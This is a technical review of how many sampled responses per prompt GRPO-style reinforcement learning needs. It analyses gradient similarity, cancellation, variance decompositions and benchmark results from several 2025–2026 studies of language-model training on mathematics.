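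The negative values for mixed pairs are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues do not say whether their gradients include the advantage. If $s_i$ is the score gradient of response $i$, its signed update is $A_i s_i$, and

$$\cos(A_i s_i, A_j s_j) = \text{sign}(A_i A_j)\cos(s_i, s_j)$$

The advantages leave the cosine between two responses' gradients unchanged if both responses are correct or both are incorrect, and flip its sign if only one is correct. Suppose all 16 responses had score gradients with a cosine of 0.5 to one another, regardless of correctness. Their signed updates would have a cosine of +0.5 within each class and −0.5 between classes, and a plot would show two separate clusters solely because of the checker's labels.

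Including the advantage would also affect the baseline. Signed updates for different prompts agree in some pairs and conflict in others, so their average similarity could be close to zero, and dividing by it would make even a modest similarity look large.

The score gradients of correct and incorrect responses can point in opposing directions even before they are multiplied by the advantage. The expected score gradient is zero, so if three-eighths of responses are correct, the average score gradient of the incorrect ones is −0.6 times that of the correct ones. Pairs with one correct and one incorrect response should then have a slightly negative dot product on average. GRPO weakens this effect when it divides each gradient by the response's length, because the expected gradient then points towards shorter responses, and both classes share this component. The sign of the cosine for mixed pairs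 therefore doesn't show which gradients Zhao and colleagues compared. Measurements that separate gradients with and without the advantage are better evidence.

### Two measures for a whole group

Chang and colleagues describe a set of $m$ responses with two numbers. To get the participation ratio, they compute the dot product of every pair of gradients, arrange the results in an $m \times m$ table called the Gram matrix, and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$:

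$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the gradients' total squared length lies along one direction. PR is 1 if all of it lies along a single direction and $m$ if it is spread evenly over $m$ directions.

Their other measure, which they call the effective sample size, uses the signed updates $u_i = A_i s_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i u_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|u_i\|^2}$$

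This compares the squared length of the combined update with the total of the squared individual lengths. Four signed updates of equal length show what each measure registers:

| Four signed updates | PR | $n_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 4 |
| All perpendicular to one another | 4 | 1 |
| Two perpendicular pairs, each cancelling itself | 2 | 0 |

For four responses, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is highest when the updates are identical and equals 1 when they are unrelated. A value below 1 means that updates cancel. Despite its name, $n_{\text{eff}}$ therefore doesn't count how many responses bring something new. PR is sensitive to redundancy but not to sign, because reversing any of the gradients leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

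In GRPO there is a simple link between similarity and cancellation. Suppose all score gradients in a group have the same length and every pair has cosine $c$. The advantages sum to zero, so whatever the responses have in common drops out of the update, and

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 1 - c, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{G}{1 + (G-1)c^2}$$

The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ does not include the group size $G$. PR levels off at $1/c^2$ as $G$ grows. With $c = 0.5$, PR is 2.9 for a group of 8 and still below 4 for a group of 256.

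### Group sizes from 2 to 256

Chang and colleagues tracked both measures during GRPO and DAPO training, mainly with distilled Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. They tested group sizes from 2 to 256, doubling the size each time. As the group size increased, PR rose more slowly than the group size, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ for the unmodified algorithms fell. In the 7-billion-parameter model, $n_{\text{eff}}$ averaged 0.31 under GRPO and 0.82 under DAPO over the last fifth of training.

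They read these results as evidence that many responses are redundant. By the formula above, an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 0.31 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.7 between score gradients, which is a lot of overlap. The DAPO figure corresponds to a cosine of only 0.18, so those updates cancel only a little more than unrelated ones would. A constant cosine gives the same $n_{\text{eff}}$ at any group size, so a flat or falling $n_{\text{eff}}$ does not by itself mean that larger groups are useless. We would need a separate calculation to find how much a further response reduces the noise in the update.

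One of their supporting measurements doesn't distinguish redundant gradients from unrelated ones. They split the total squared length of a group's score gradients into a part shared by all responses and a residual that differs between them. As groups grew, the residual's share rose and then levelled off, which they take as confirmation that useful new directions run out. But the share would also rise and level off if the gradients were perpendicular and equal in length, with no redundancy. It would then be $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, which is 50% for a group of 2, 87.5% for 8 and 99.6% for 256.

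The $n_{\text{eff}}$ figures do help with the question about BPPO. Take a group with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, and let $c_{\text{same}}$ and $c_{\text{mixed}}$ be the cosines of score gradients for same-class and mixed pairs. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 1 - c_{\text{same}} + \frac{G}{2}(c_{\text{same}} - c_{\text{mixed}})$$

Chang and colleagues found that $n_{\text{eff}}$ was below 1 and did not climb with group size. It would be above 1 and climb steeply if score gradients were similar in same-class pairs and opposed in mixed pairs. For a group of eight, a value below 1 requires mixed pairs to be at least three-quarters as similar as same-class pairs. If $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.31, a same-class cosine of 0.8 would go with a mixed cosine of 0.77.

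In these models, the score gradients of correct and incorrect responses probably point in much the same direction. The simplest explanation for the negative values for mixed pairs in BPPO is that Zhao and colleagues compared signed updates. This is an inference, because the two studies used different models, tasks and approximations. If it is right, the BPPO measurement is good evidence that same-class responses overlap, but little evidence about whether the model's gradients distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

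### Reweighting the advantages

Chang and colleagues designed SALT to reduce the cancellation. It keeps every response and changes only the advantages, in four steps:

1. Compute output-layer gradients for all $m$ responses in the batch and form the Gram matrix.
2. Take the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where $k$ is PR rounded to a whole number. Let $P$ be the projection onto them.
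3. Compute $\alpha = \max(0,\ 1 - n_{\text{eff}})$, which is large when the updates cancel strongly.
4. Replace the list of advantages $a$ with

$$a' = Pa + \alpha(I - P)[a]_+$$

where $[a]_+$ is the same list with negative advantages set to zero. $Pa$ keeps the part of the advantages that lies along the batch's main directions. The other term adds back some of the rest, but only from responses that did better than their group's average. The result is deliberately biased, and Chang and colleagues do not claim that it estimates the GRPO gradient.

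With SALT, $n_{\text{eff}}$ rose from 0.31 to 0.80 under GRPO and from 0.82 to 1.00 under DAPO. Part of the increase follows from the construction, because the projection removes parts of the advantage list that lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. These parts add to the denominator of $n_{\text{eff}}$ but contribute little to the combined update. SALT's combined update differed from GRPO's by only 16% of the GRPO update's length, so its squared length could have grown by at most about a third, far less than the 2.6-fold rise in $n_{\text{eff}}$.

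Two controls support the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues kept SALT's new advantages but assigned them to the wrong responses, either at random or according to a random set of directions. Under GRPO, $n_{\text{eff}}$ still rose to 0.43 in the first control (a quarter of the full gain) and to 0.55 in the second (half of it).

Accuracy is therefore the more informative test. Chang and colleagues averaged it over five benchmarks (two years of the AIME competition, GSM8K, 500 MATH problems and the science test GPQA), with the same number of responses and updates for both methods:

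| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SALT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 33.2% | 37.2% |

The average gain was 2.4 points in the main experiments, which covered the two distilled models, two datasets and both algorithms, with five random seeds each. Accuracy fell in one of the 40 comparisons, where adding SALT to DAPO on the smaller model lowered the AIME 2024 score from 31.1% to 30.6%. On other tasks, gains were larger where cancellation was stronger, ranging from 1.1 points on a basic programming test to 3.7 on logic puzzles.

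Using the gradients' actual directions seems to matter. When random directions replaced the eigenvectors, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.2%, the same as with plain GRPO. Keeping only $Pa$ gave 51.9%. However, the baseline was weak, since GRPO had improved this model by less than a point, from 50.3%, in a run of roughly 230 batches. Zeng and colleagues also found that changing the averaging rule alone made differences as large as SALT's gains.

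SALT also saves no computation, because it still generates every response and backpropagates through it. Its extra calculations made training 7.7% slower on average. Its results suggest that gradient similarity can help decide how much weight to give each response, but they don't show that some responses can be dropped.

### Token overlap as a cheap substitute

Comparing the text of two responses takes far less computation than comparing their gradients. In *Learn from the Gap*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity in text predicts similarity in gradients. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text as input, on two sets of geometry problems. From each set they sampled 256 problems at different points in training, for a total of 2,048 responses, and compared pairs with the same prompt and advantage.

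Yang and colleagues measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct short token sequences that both responses contain divided by the number that appear in either. On both datasets, pairs with more overlap had more similar gradients, and they describe the correlation as strong. Comparing only pairs with equal advantages also removes the ambiguity over signs, because multiplying both gradients by the same number leaves their cosine unchanged.

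The finding fits the formula for the output-layer gradient, in which shared tokens in similar contexts directly raise the dot product. But each dataset has a single correlation covering pairs from many problems, so some of it could reflect differences between problems. For example, a problem with one obvious solution might produce responses that are alike in both wording and gradient. This limits the finding's practical use, because a training program choosing between responses to one prompt needs the correlation to hold within that prompt.

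The comparison also doesn't cover pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. A correct solution and one with a single arithmetic slip may share nearly all their wording. If overlap in wording predicts gradient similarity for these pairs too, their score gradients are nearly the same. Because their advantages have opposite signs, their updates then nearly cancel, leaving mostly the difference at the slip and after it.

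### Prompts that a model fails to learn

Chen and colleagues looked for exactly this kind of cancellation and concluded that there was little of it. They wanted to know why some prompts stay difficult even though the model occasionally answers them correctly during training. They call a prompt hard if the untrained model solves it in fewer than 10% of attempts, and unlearnable if its success rate is still below 10% after training. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH three times, 30% of the hard prompts were unlearnable in every run and 26% were learnable in every run. (Others never produced a correct response.)

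Chen and colleagues replayed old successes so that every group of eight responses had exactly one correct response, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable prompts remained. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone barely raised the reward, even with groups of 64.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the gradients of incorrect responses were cancelling those of correct ones. Before training, the gradients of correct and incorrect responses to the same hard prompt were highly similar, whether or not the prompt was learnable. During training, the two gradients became opposed for learnable prompts, as they were for easy ones, but stayed aligned for unlearnable prompts. Because they treat a negative cosine between gradients as the sign of interference, they rejected cancellation as the explanation.

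That conclusion is sound if the comparison used signed updates, because aligned signed updates reinforce each other. If it used score gradients, the same result means the opposite. The GRPO update comes from the difference between the average score gradients of correct and incorrect responses, so it nearly vanishes when the two averages are similar. On learnable prompts, the averages would become less similar during training and give the update a clear direction. On unlearnable prompts they would stay similar, and cancellation would be a good explanation for the failure to learn.

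Chen and colleagues do not say which gradients they used for this test. In another analysis, of correct responses only, they used gradients of the GRPO loss, which includes the advantage, and their criterion for interference also assumes signed updates. On the other hand, similarity was high before training, as it should be for score gradients if correct and incorrect responses have a lot in common, which the $n_{\text{eff}}$ figures from Chang and colleagues suggest. This evidence is too thin to tell which gradients they used, so the study can't rule out cancellation.

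The comparisons differ in other ways too:

| Source | Model and task | What they compared | Stage of training | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | single responses, largest entries | during GRPO, point not given | not stated |
| Chang and colleagues | mainly distilled Qwen 1.5B and 7B, mathematics | single responses, output layer | throughout | kept separate |
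| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, geometry | single responses with equal advantages | several epochs | no effect on the cosine |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | class averages, random adapter | before and during | not stated |

Averaging has a surprisingly large effect. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses per prompt and combined those of each class into one gradient. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each response and keeps what they share. Suppose every pair of individual gradients has a cosine of just 0.1. The average of 100 correct responses and the average of 100 incorrect ones would then have a cosine of

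$$\frac{0.1}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1} = 0.92$$

Class averages can therefore have a cosine of 0.92 even when the gradients of individual responses have little in common, so this figure can't be compared with a cosine between two single responses. GRPO uses groups of perhaps eight or sixteen responses, somewhere between single responses and class averages.

Gradient similarity also depends on the stage of training, since gradients on learnable prompts went from aligned to opposed within one run. Easy prompts behaved differently from hard ones from the start. Before training, the gradients of correct responses to different easy prompts had cosines above 0.7 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. After 50 steps, they were much more spread out. Similarity also varies by model family. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, most of these cosines were below 0.6. The BPPO and token-overlap measurements all used Qwen models, so responses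 from other models may overlap less.

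## When does another response add information to the update?

Another response to the same prompt adds the most information when the noise in the batch gradient comes from random variation between responses rather than from the choice of prompts. On two mathematics datasets, nearly all of the measured noise came from the responses, so another response to the same prompt added almost as much information as a response to a new one, however similar the responses looked.

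### Similar gradients and correlated gradients

The model samples the responses to a prompt independently, so once we know the prompt, one response tells us nothing more about the next. Their signed updates can still be similar, because they all lie close to a common average. When they do, a few responses are enough to estimate that average direction for the prompt. Papers on redundant responses often confuse this similarity with statistical dependence.

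Responses to the same prompt are correlated only relative to the average over all prompts. Two responses to one geometry problem tend to differ from that average in the same way because they share the problem. Opinion polls that interview several people in each household have the same difficulty. The fourth interview in a household is valid, but it provides more information about the household than about the country.

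Suppose for now that the baseline is the prompt's true expected reward, so that responses in a group do not affect one another's advantages. The signed update from response $j$ to prompt $i$ is then

$$u_{ij} = g + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $g$ is the average over all prompts and responses, $a_i$ is the distance from there to prompt $i$'s own average, and $e_{ij}$ is the distance from that average to this particular response. Both deviations average zero. Let $V_b$ be the mean squared length of $a_i$ (the between-prompt variance) and $V_w$ that of $e_{ij}$ (the within-prompt variance). A batch of $B$ prompts averages $B$ independent values of $a_i$ and $BG$ independent values of $e_{ij}$, so its gradient has variance

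$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{G}\right)$$

More prompts reduce both terms, but more responses per prompt reduce only the second.

The intraclass correlation, $r = V_b/(V_b + V_w)$, is the share of a single update's variance that comes from the prompt. It is also the correlation between two updates for the same prompt. In terms of $r$, the variance is

$$\frac{V_b + V_w}{BG}\,\big[1 + (G-1)r\big]$$

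If every response came from a different prompt, the bracket would be 1. A group of $G$ responses is therefore worth

$$\frac{G}{1 + (G-1)r}$$

responses from separate prompts. With $G = 16$ and $r = 0.3$, that is 16/5.5, or 2.9. Even an infinitely large group would be worth only $1/r$, or 3.3.

### The noise in the group mean

GRPO doesn't know the true expected reward, and its substitute, the group mean, makes the responses depend on one another. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, handle this by rewriting the gradient for one prompt as an average over all pairs of responses:

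$$\hat g(x) = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}(s_i - s_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score gradient of response $i$ and $R_i$ its reward. The formula is for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and with the mean of the *other* responses as the baseline. Statisticians call an average over pairs like this a U-statistic, and a standard decomposition from 1948 gives its variance. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, use it to obtain the exact variance of the batch gradient:

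$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{G} + \frac{V_m}{G(G-1)}\right)$$

The additional term comes from the noise in the baseline. $V_m$ is mostly the squared length of the score gradients multiplied by the variance of the reward. Gong and colleagues found that $V_m$ was within 10% of $V_w$ in all five tasks they measured. The noisy baseline therefore roughly doubles the within-prompt noise in a group of two, but adds about a seventh in a group of eight and a fifteenth in a group of 16. Zhou and colleagues show that in large groups GRPO does as well as an algorithm that knows the true expected reward.

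To measure the terms, Gong and colleagues sampled 3,200 responses to each of 3,200 prompts, more than ten million responses per task (640 of each for DAPO-Math-17k). They took gradients from the last four of 28 layers at training step 150. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B for DAPO-Math-17k and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the other tasks. The ratios they report give these values:

| Task | $r$ | Worth of 16 responses | Least noisy group size |
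|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 0.12 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 0.035 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Prime factorisation | 0.022 | 12.1 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 0.003 | 15.3 | 18 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 0.002 | 15.6 | 24 |

The worth of 16 responses does not account for baseline noise. The last column includes this noise and assumes a fixed total number of responses, so larger groups mean fewer prompts. The best group size is then $1 + \sqrt{V_m/V_b}$.

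Going from 8 to 16 responses per prompt, with the same prompts, would cut the variance by 52% on GSM8K, by 27% on base conversion, and by slightly more than 10% with $r = 0.3$. With the total number of responses fixed, groups of two would have 73% more variance than groups of 16 on GSM8K, but 31% less on base conversion.

These results come from one stage of training and one part of the network. The later paper found that the best group size changes during training, and that the size chosen at the first step was usually too large for later steps. Zhou and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the later paper, had concluded that the best size depends only on the data and the model.

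The intraclass correlation is also easy to overestimate. If we estimate the between-prompt variance $V_b$ by averaging the updates from a handful of responses to each prompt and taking the variance of those averages, the result includes the noise in each average. With eight responses per prompt on GSM8K, this method would give an estimate about 46 times too high. Any report of a large $r$ from ordinary training groups needs to correct for this noise.

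An extra response can also help without adding a new gradient direction. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K and found that the response gradients spanned only about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. The model still learned faster with larger groups. The update is a single vector at any group size, and extra responses make that vector more accurate.

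### What centring cancels

An $r$ of 0.003 seems hard to square with the strong similarity between the score gradients of responses to one prompt. The advantages explain how both can be true. Let $\bar s$ be the average score gradient in a group. The advantages sum to zero, so

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i (s_i - \bar s) + \frac{\bar s}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i (s_i - \bar s)$$

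Anything common to all the score gradients cancels, and only differences between responses move the model. Two score gradients can have a cosine of 0.7 because of a large shared component, while the parts that survive are almost unrelated. (The two sets of measurements come from different models and layers, so this shows only that they are compatible.)

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, prove a slightly more general version. Subtracting the mean reward, the mean score gradient or both gives exactly the same update for every sample. Apart from a constant factor, this update is the sample covariance between reward and score gradient.

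Subtracting the group's mean reward usually removes noise. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the update has an extra term, $\bar R\,\bar s$, the mean reward times the mean score gradient. On average this term contributes only $1/G$ of the true gradient, and the rest is chance. For a prompt that the model solves nine times in ten, $\bar R$ is close to 0.9, so the term pushes the model strongly towards whatever it happened to write this time, including details that don't explain why some responses were correct and others were not, such as the wording of the restated question and the format of the answer.

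Centring removes signal when the responses share something that matters. Suppose all eight responses choose a good method but only three carry it out correctly. The update favours careful execution but gives the method no credit, because the group contains no response without it for comparison. Over many groups the method does get credit, since some groups include a response that uses a different method. But if the model uses the method 99% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight contain such a response, compared with 15% of groups of 16. The same holds for a mistake that nearly every response makes.

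*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO's zero-sum advantages hinder exploration. It analyses a simplified model in which every possible response has its own logit. If the advantages sum to $C$, the logit of an unsampled response changes in proportion to $-C$ times its probability. In GRPO $C$ is zero, so the logit does not change. The response's probability can still change, because the logits of the sampled responses do. In a real network, updates to sampled responses can also affect unsampled ones through shared parameters.

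Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with groups of eight and divided the positive advantages by ten, which made the sum of the advantages negative. On all three benchmarks, the model was then more likely than one trained with plain GRPO to solve a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, and its lead widened as $k$ grew. Multiplying the positive advantages by ten instead made the results worse at large $k$ on two of the three benchmarks. But dividing them also made the model's output steadily more random, and late in training the number of prompts with no correct response suddenly rose. The component that centring removes can apparently be useful, but adding a fixed amount of it is unsafe.

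Centring the rewards cancels a gradient term only if that term is exactly the same for every response. Han and Hu show that clipping importance ratios token by token introduces a term that differs between responses. Without clipping, the weighted score gradient of the next token averages zero at every point in a response, but clipping gives it a small non-zero average that depends on the text so far. These averages add up to a different total for each response, so subtracting the mean reward leaves a bias whenever the total is correlated with the reward. Using a single clipped ratio for the whole response, as GSPO does, avoids this bias because the average is then the same for every response to a prompt.

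Han and Hu recall an older result that the least noisy baseline is not the plain group mean but an average that weights each reward by the squared norm of its response's score gradient. Longer responses have larger score gradients, and they argue that these responses also tend to earn higher rewards. If so, the baseline should be somewhat above the group mean.

### The chance of a contrast

Only differences count, so with binary rewards a group has to be mixed to contribute. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ responses are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are incorrect with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is

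$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 2$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

This is the main argument for large groups, but it is weaker than the table suggests when the total number of responses is fixed. With $p = 0.1$ and 16 responses, an average of 1.6 are correct, whether the responses form one group or eight pairs. In a group of 16, practically every success has failures to contrast with. In a pair, a success goes unused only when the other response is also correct, so the eight pairs still use an average of 1.44 of the 1.6 successes. The responses that go unused in pairs are mostly failures, which are plentiful on a hard prompt. The main disadvantage of pairs is the baseline noise from the variance formula, which arises because each success is compared with a single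 failure instead of about fifteen.

Training only on mixed groups may seem to introduce bias. According to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, the mean reward of mixed groups overstates the success rate on hard prompts and understates it on easy ones. For a prompt with a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight, the mean reward of mixed groups averages 0.18. They conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts.

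Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias vanishes once the zero-signal groups are counted. Those groups contribute nothing to the gradient, so replacing them with groups from newly sampled prompts, as DAPO does, makes the average update larger without changing its direction. They also report that giving hard prompts more weight improved accuracy. That improvement probably comes from the added emphasis on hard prompts rather than from correcting a biased gradient.

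In a mixed group, the multiplier on the contrast is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which Bay and Yearick call the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds because each reward is 0 or 1 and so equals its own square. The mean reward and the mean squared reward are then both $k/G$, and the variance is $k/G - k^2/G^2$. The product $k(G-k)$ is also the number of pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, the only pairs that contribute to the U-statistic. At a given group size, a group's weight is therefore proportional to the number of such pairs under Dr. GRPO and to the square root of that number under GRPO. Yu and colleagues reach the same expression by summing the absolute advantages in a group, which gives $2G\sigma$.

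The pairs overlap, so their number overstates the information in them. If a single score gradient has variance $V$ in either class, the difference between the two class averages has variance

$$V\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{G-k}\right)$$

Another response adds the most information when it belongs to the rarer class. With three correct and five incorrect responses, the variance is $0.53V$. One more failure would reduce it by 6%, and one more success by 16%. With one success and seven failures, an eighth failure would reduce the variance by less than 2%, but a second success would reduce it by 44%. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) attributes noisy updates on hard prompts to this lack of successes, because when $k = 1$ the correct side of the contrast is a single response and nothing is averaged. A response's class is not known until it has been generated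 and scored, but this happens before the update phase.

### The case for two responses

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) build a theory of GRPO on this contrast by comparing GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses one answer of each kind from a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO uses however many correct and incorrect responses the model has just produced. On this reading, the group serves to supply both sides of the contrast rather than to estimate the expected reward. A larger group only provides a larger sample, and the smallest group that can contain a contrast has two responses.

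Their claim that two responses give an unbiased gradient is correct, and the pair formula shows why. Every pair has the same expected contribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 - s_2)(R_1 - R_2)\right] = \mathbb{E}[R\,s] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$$

and this is the policy gradient, so averaging over more pairs does not change the expectation. In a mixed pair $\sigma$ is always 1/2, so dividing by it just doubles the update.

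In larger groups, however, dividing by $\sigma$ changes what GRPO maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with binary rewards the expected update for a prompt is the gradient of an increasing function of $p$. The slope of this function multiplies the prompt's accuracy gradient. For groups of two, their formula gives $p$ itself, so prompts with $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$ get the same multiplier. For very large groups, the function is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The multiplier at $p = 0.1$ is then 1.67 times the multiplier at $p = 0.5$, compared with about 1.5 times in groups of 16. Two responses therefore give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of plain accuracy, but not of the gradient GRPO follows with 16 responses. Wu and colleagues derive the same factor for large groups and treat it as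 a design choice. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to plain accuracy, so switching to plain accuracy isn't necessarily a loss.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Wu and colleagues argue that the noise depends on the total number of responses in a batch, so using eight times as many prompts makes up for groups an eighth of the size. Their proof treats all these responses as independent draws from one distribution. This leaves out two of the three terms in the variance formula: the between-prompt variance, which favours small groups, and the baseline noise, which favours large ones. On base conversion, leaving them out makes groups of two responses look worse than they are, and on GSM8K it hides a 73% increase in variance.

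They also argue that subtracting the incorrect gradient reduces noise by itself. The incorrect gradient serves as a control variate, a correlated quantity that is subtracted to cancel shared fluctuations. Their proposition requires a positive covariance between the correct and incorrect gradients, which they attribute to the common model and prompt. But given the prompt, the two responses are independent, so their gradients can be similar but have zero covariance. The variance of the difference is then the *sum* of the two variances. Any positive covariance must come from variation between prompts, so the subtraction can remove only that kind of noise, while the incorrect response adds noise of its own.

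Hard prompts are the most obvious worry about groups of two, but the theory holds up better here. Wu and colleagues show that eight successive pairs are at least as likely to include a correct response as one group of 16, provided that the model's success rate $p$ never falls below its starting value. With $p$ fixed at 0.1, both have an 81% chance. A correct response contributes to the update only if the other response in its pair is incorrect, but the chance of at least one such mixed pair is still 80%. If the model improves between pairs, later pairs are more likely to include a correct response.

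The argument depends on equal numbers of attempts, though. In the main experiment, both versions made ten passes over the training prompts, so the model had 20 attempts at each prompt with groups of two and 160 with groups of 16. If the model solves a prompt once in a hundred attempts on average and doesn't improve during training, the chance of at least one correct response is 18% with groups of two and 80% with groups of 16.

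## How many responses should each prompt get?

Groups of two can nearly match groups of 16 if each update uses more prompts to compensate. Larger groups matter more when most prompts are ones the model almost always or almost never solves, because small groups then rarely contain both correct and incorrect responses. Several methods therefore vary the number of responses from prompt to prompt. With the same total number of responses, they have improved accuracy by an average of roughly one to four points over groups of equal size.

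### Two responses or sixteen

Wu and colleagues tested groups of two on three models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained all three on the 7,500 problems of MATH, and the two Qwen models also on 7,500 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. They report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. Averaged over their five mathematics benchmarks, the accuracies were:

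| Model and training data | Untrained | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours (2 / 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| Distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 / 17.7 |

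The 98.1% includes the accuracy the models had before training. Groups of two kept about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy. This share was lowest for the distilled model, at 85%, and slightly above 100% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH.

Both versions used 512 responses in each update, drawn from 32 prompts with groups of 16 and from 256 prompts with groups of two. Over the same ten passes through the data, the two-response version therefore made an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues multiplied its learning rate by eight to compensate. It also used 150,000 responses in total instead of 1.2 million. This comparison doesn't show how well groups of 16 would have done with 150,000 responses. A longer run on MATH comes closer to showing this, because Wu and colleagues plotted test scores against time. In that run they replaced zero-signal pairs with new prompts,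 and groups of two reached a higher score than groups of 16 in less time.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, got a much worse result from small groups with the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on a set of 40,000 mathematics problems and varied only the number of responses per prompt:

| Responses per prompt | Minutes per step | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
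|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.3 | 34.0% | 60.9% |
| 8 | 23.7 | 32.1% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 20.1 | 31.8% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 16.3 | 31.3% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 28.2% | 57.9% |
| Untrained model | – | 16.2% | 50.5% |

Here groups of two kept only 67% of the improvement in average accuracy, probably because the batches were smaller. Compute per step fell in proportion to the group size, so Zhang and colleagues evidently did not add prompts when they removed responses. On GSM8K, the 73% increase in gradient variance at a fixed total number of responses would become a 14-fold increase if the number of prompts were fixed instead.

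Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found in *CPPO* that larger groups improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Training time grew multiplicatively with group size. They concluded that smaller groups would risk losing too much accuracy, so they generated full groups and trained on part of each. In their sweep, too, the amount of training data grows with group size, so the results support using more responses, but not specifically more responses *per prompt*.

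### Hundreds of responses per prompt

At the other extreme, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, used groups of 512. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of training with groups of 16. They then continued training it on 64 H100 GPUs, once with each group size:

| Training | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic and puzzles |
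|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| Groups of 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| Groups of 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| Groups of 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Groups of 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

After 98 hours, the large groups had passed the small groups' final result at 134 hours. But when Liu and colleagues compared the two models on more than 10,000 individual problems after about 140 hours each, the large-group model was only a third of a percentage point more accurate, a difference that is statistically significant because there were so many problems.

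In this run, groups of 512 produced about three times as many usable responses per second of generation as groups of 16. The larger batches let the GPUs generate 72 responses per second instead of 37, and 62% of the groups contained both correct and incorrect responses, compared with 41% of the groups of 16. The other 38% of the groups of 512 were all correct or all incorrect, so the model's success rate on many prompts must have been within a fraction of a percentage point of 0 or 100%.

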